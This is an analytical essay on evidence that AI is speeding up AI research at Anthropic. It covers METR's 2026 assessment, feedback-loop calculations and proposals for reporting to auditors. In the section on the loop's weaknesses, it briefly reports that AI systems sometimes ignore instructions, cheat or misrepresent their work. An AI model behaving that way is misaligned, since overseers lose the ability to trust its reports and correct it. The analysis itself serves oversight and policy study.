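METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on staff numbers, training compute, AI use and the scores of released and unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

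METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On the original index, each doubling of effective compute adds roughly the same number of points. If AECI works the same way, twice as many points a year means about twice as many doublings. A company whose effective compute used to double four times a year, a 16-fold gain, would now double it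 eight times, a 256-fold gain.

Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. Including them makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

The result also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including them hides some of Anthropic's real gain.

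METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and the contributions simply add together, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

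The public cannot check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and list the important gaps. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not settle the matter.

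The speed-up surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers much more than it speeds up overall progress. Part of that progress comes from more training compute, which AI researchers do not supply. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

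Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and substitute for each other with an elasticity of exactly 1, labour has to grow ninefold to make algorithmic progress three times as fast. Cotra allows for a smaller speedup and gets a range of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold, close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff report.

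The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because reported uplifts tend to be too high and Cotra's estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If experimental compute grew faster than usual during the year, less of the gain came from labour. If compute is harder to replace than Cotra assumes, the required uplift could be far above ten.

Cotra suggests that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubling of the pace is not evidence that it will double again, because the sudden arrival of many AI workers can cause a burst of progress even when the returns to research are too low to sustain an acceleration. To distinguish such a burst from a sustained acceleration, METR would have to see the pace keep rising after accounting for growth in staff and all kinds of compute.

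### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra, to meet it the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs.

Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold in the public version of its August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above twofold plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

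According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1 (the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

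### Evidence that the loop is still weak

AI still cannot do some of the work of AI research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which take experienced researchers hours or days to complete. AI systems also sometimes ignore instructions, cheat or misrepresent what they have done, so people have to intervene. High benchmark scores do not always lead to real productivity gains.

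Both these failures and the poor results of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research are good reason to doubt that AI could already replace human researchers. However, these failures do not measure how much AI contributes to research across a company.

These weaknesses are compatible with METR's results. Anthropic's staff can choose the methods and let AI do the engineering, which may be enough to double the speed of progress on well-specified tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI can speed up narrow work, such as improving efficiency, without causing broad or explosive progress. METR's evidence doesn't rule this out, because it also comes largely from tasks with clear answers.

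The futurist Ramez Naam makes a more general case against an explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He thinks companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

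Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment is strong evidence against this, at least for Anthropic. His claim about the strength of the loop could still be true, because progress can speed up even if the loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration without more staff or chips. Naam says he could be wrong and that the debate needs better data.

### A calculation of the loop's strength

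Naam relies on the model that Cunningham and colleagues published earlier the same month. They calculate how much each gain in AI ability would have to increase research effort for progress to accelerate on its own. The condition is

return to research × index points from better algorithms × extra research effort per point > 1

Efficiency and research effort are both tripling every year, so the return to research is 1. This means effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace steady.

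They estimate the middle term from how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute, assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises scores as much as doubling compute. The estimate is 6.5, which means each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

There is almost no direct evidence on the last term, so they calculate the value it would need:

1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x > 0.15

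Research effort therefore has to rise by about 15 per cent with each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues use the period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They treat the fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff reported for Mythos Preview as the total gain over those 16 points, which works out at about 9 per cent a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by 48 per cent. This speeds up research, but without more staff or chips, effort would have to rise by 100 per cent to keep progress from slowing.

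Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and expect the loop to become stronger. They also think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. With the 1.4-fold to twofold uplift from METR's survey, and everything else unchanged, the loop would have to be about four to seven times stronger to sustain itself, which is close to Naam's range.

### Testing the result

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table applies the formula from the paper by Cunningham and colleagues to other estimates of that speed, keeping all other inputs, including the growth of research effort, unchanged. These calculations are not in the paper.

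| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per index point | Observed 9 per cent as a share of what is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent | 118 per cent |

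With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. Research effort then has to rise by only 39 per cent with each doubling of efficiency, and the observed rise is 48 per cent. The same data switch from implying a fading loop to implying a self-sustaining acceleration at about sevenfold growth.

The tenfold figure covers the whole process of developing a model, while the threefold figure covers only the initial training. Staff and research compute go into the whole process, so the tenfold figure arguably matches them better. But it implies a return to research of 2.1, which is above the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from publication records.

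Other corrections can change the result back. Uplift measures how much more people achieve, but research also depends on compute for experiments. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a fourfold uplift only doubles total effort. Effort then rises by about 22 per cent with each doubling of efficiency, which is too little even with tenfold growth.

Research effort may also be growing more than threefold a year, given OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding compute. If the compute that runs AI researchers accounts for a tenth of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year while other inputs triple, total effort grows about 4.3-fold. For tenfold growth in efficiency, this raises the threshold from about 7 to 10 per cent, just above the observed 9 per cent.

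However, averaging over 16 points could hide a recent strengthening of the loop. If the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight points, a doubling of efficiency would now multiply research effort by about 2.2, enough for acceleration even with threefold growth. Cunningham and colleagues expect newer models to help more per point, since GPT-5 raised research productivity over GPT-4 much more than GPT-2 did over GPT-1.

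METR's assessment raises another problem for the estimated return to research, which comes from a simple division that assumes steady growth. Anthropic's growth has not been steady if its pace has doubled since October 2025. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the method may fail during an acceleration, and they leave measuring returns in that case to future work.

The calibration doesn't show whether the loop can already sustain itself, because plausible inputs put the loop on either side of the threshold. Only AI companies have the figures for the inputs that matter most.

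### What companies would need to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most.

| Missing information | What it would help to determine | What a company could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | The return to research, and so the threshold | Training compute for models released since 2024 |
| Efficiency at different scales | Whether better algorithms still help with a fixed stock of chips | The same estimates for small and large models |
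| Staff | How fast human research effort is growing | Numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers |
| Experimental compute | Whether experiments limit progress | Spending on experiments in each research area over time |
| Compute that runs AI researchers | How much of the effort comes from AI | Its share of research spending and its growth |
| AI's contribution to discoveries | Whether AI finds improvements or only carries them out | The share of technical advances that AI produced |

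Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on spending on the compute that runs AI researchers. OpenAI's 100-fold increase over six months would be far more useful if the company also published the share at the start or end of that period.

Total research spending can be used to check the separate figures, but only if a suitable price index adjusts it for changing prices. If spending doubles while the price of compute halves, a company that buys only compute has quadrupled its research effort, while one that spends everything on salaries has only doubled it, or increased it by less if wages rose. No existing index fits a business whose compute gets cheaper while its wages do not, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies construct their own.

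An easy way to learn about bottlenecks is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, neither input can easily replace the other. The answers would have the same errors as uplift surveys. A randomised trial that gave some teams a better model would be more reliable, and would directly measure how much research productivity rises with each index point.

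Companies have a reason to keep much of this information private, since rivals could learn from it which research is worth copying. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that companies give standardised reports, which need not be public, to governments and independent auditors. They say current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to report. They also want the reports to cover how companies supervise internal AI systems, how they decide to use those systems more widely, and any incidents involving them.

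Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. Officials outside Anthropic and METR could then examine the redacted evidence. But they would need comparable figures from several companies over several generations of models to find out whether the loop is getting stronger.
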